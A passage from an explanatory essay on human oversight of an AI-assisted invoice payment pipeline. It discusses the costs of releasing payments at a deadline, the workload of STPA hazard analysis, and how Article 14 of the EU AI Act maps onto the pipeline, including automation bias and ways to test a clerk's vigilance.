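The omission affects the payment pipeline's most cautious requirement, that no payment should be released just because the clerk hasn't responded. Suppose that paying late costs £40 and that the shop never recovers a quarter of its overpayments. A double payment of £1,620 then costs £405 on average. By the formula from the school bus example, releasing the payment at the deadline is cheaper if the chance that it is wrong is below 40 / (40 + 405), or about 9%. Drafts for small invoices from regular suppliers may well be wrong less often than that. The calculation ignores that the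 clerk has less reason to read the queue if payments go out anyway. Still, the shop might reasonably release small payments at the deadline if they pass the goods-received rule, but STPA provides no way to work out where to set the limit.

The method also takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. In their example, each control action adds at most four unsafe actions and 16 scenarios, so doubling the control actions doubles the work, although they say the number can grow exponentially. The payment pipeline's seven control actions could give 28 unsafe actions and 112 scenarios. Somebody would have to review each one, even though many would be trivial.

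Language models can write the lists, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues report high accuracy on a case from the handbook. But they measured accuracy partly by how many of the model's suggestions an engineer accepted as valid, which doesn't show what the model missed. Two earlier studies they cite found that at most about half of such output was correct. An engineer who reads 112 fluent scenarios from a model is also a final reviewer, with the same temptation to accept what looks plausible.

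The analysis can only cover what is in the control structure. The owner's card payments were missing from it, and they came up only because the analyst asked what else could change the shop's debts. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that system failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. They also cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a prescription drug monitoring system and a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

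### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. Paying a supplier's invoice is almost certainly in neither group, but Article 14 is a useful test of the shop's design.

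The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The table lists some of the article's requirements alongside the payment pipeline.

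| Article 14 | Payment pipeline |
|---|---|
| Overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do | The label states what the check compared, and "not checked" is a possible result |
| Overseers stay aware of automation bias | The clerk sees the invoice and past payments next to the draft |
| Overseers can disregard or override the output | The clerk can reject any payment, and the software confirms that it has removed it |
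| Overseers can stop the system in a safe state | Payments stay unpaid until somebody approves them |

The second row is the loosest fit. A clerk can know all about automation bias and still approve the £4,860, because nothing on her original screen suggested a problem. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that by focusing on AI providers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer can undo a provider's good design by giving the clerk seven minutes for work that needs fifteen.

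It is also unclear how anyone would test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that no clear standards exist yet for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. The shop could at least measure something relevant by planting a few wrong payments each month and counting how many the clerk approves, provided the bank software could never send them. Lecomte and Germain propose a log that pairs each of the model's proposals with the solver's verdict, partly with Article 14 in mind. Such a log would show that the checks ran, but not whether the clerk notices errors, which the planted payments would test.

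Article 14 is stricter than the shop about remote biometric identification systems, such as live face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. As with the school bus, the second check is most useful if the second person has other evidence.

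Article 14 does not specify where a rejection should go. Other parts of the Act require providers to monitor their systems after sale, but under Article 14 alone, a clerk who rejected the same supplier's carried-forward balance every month for a year would be overseeing the system as intended.
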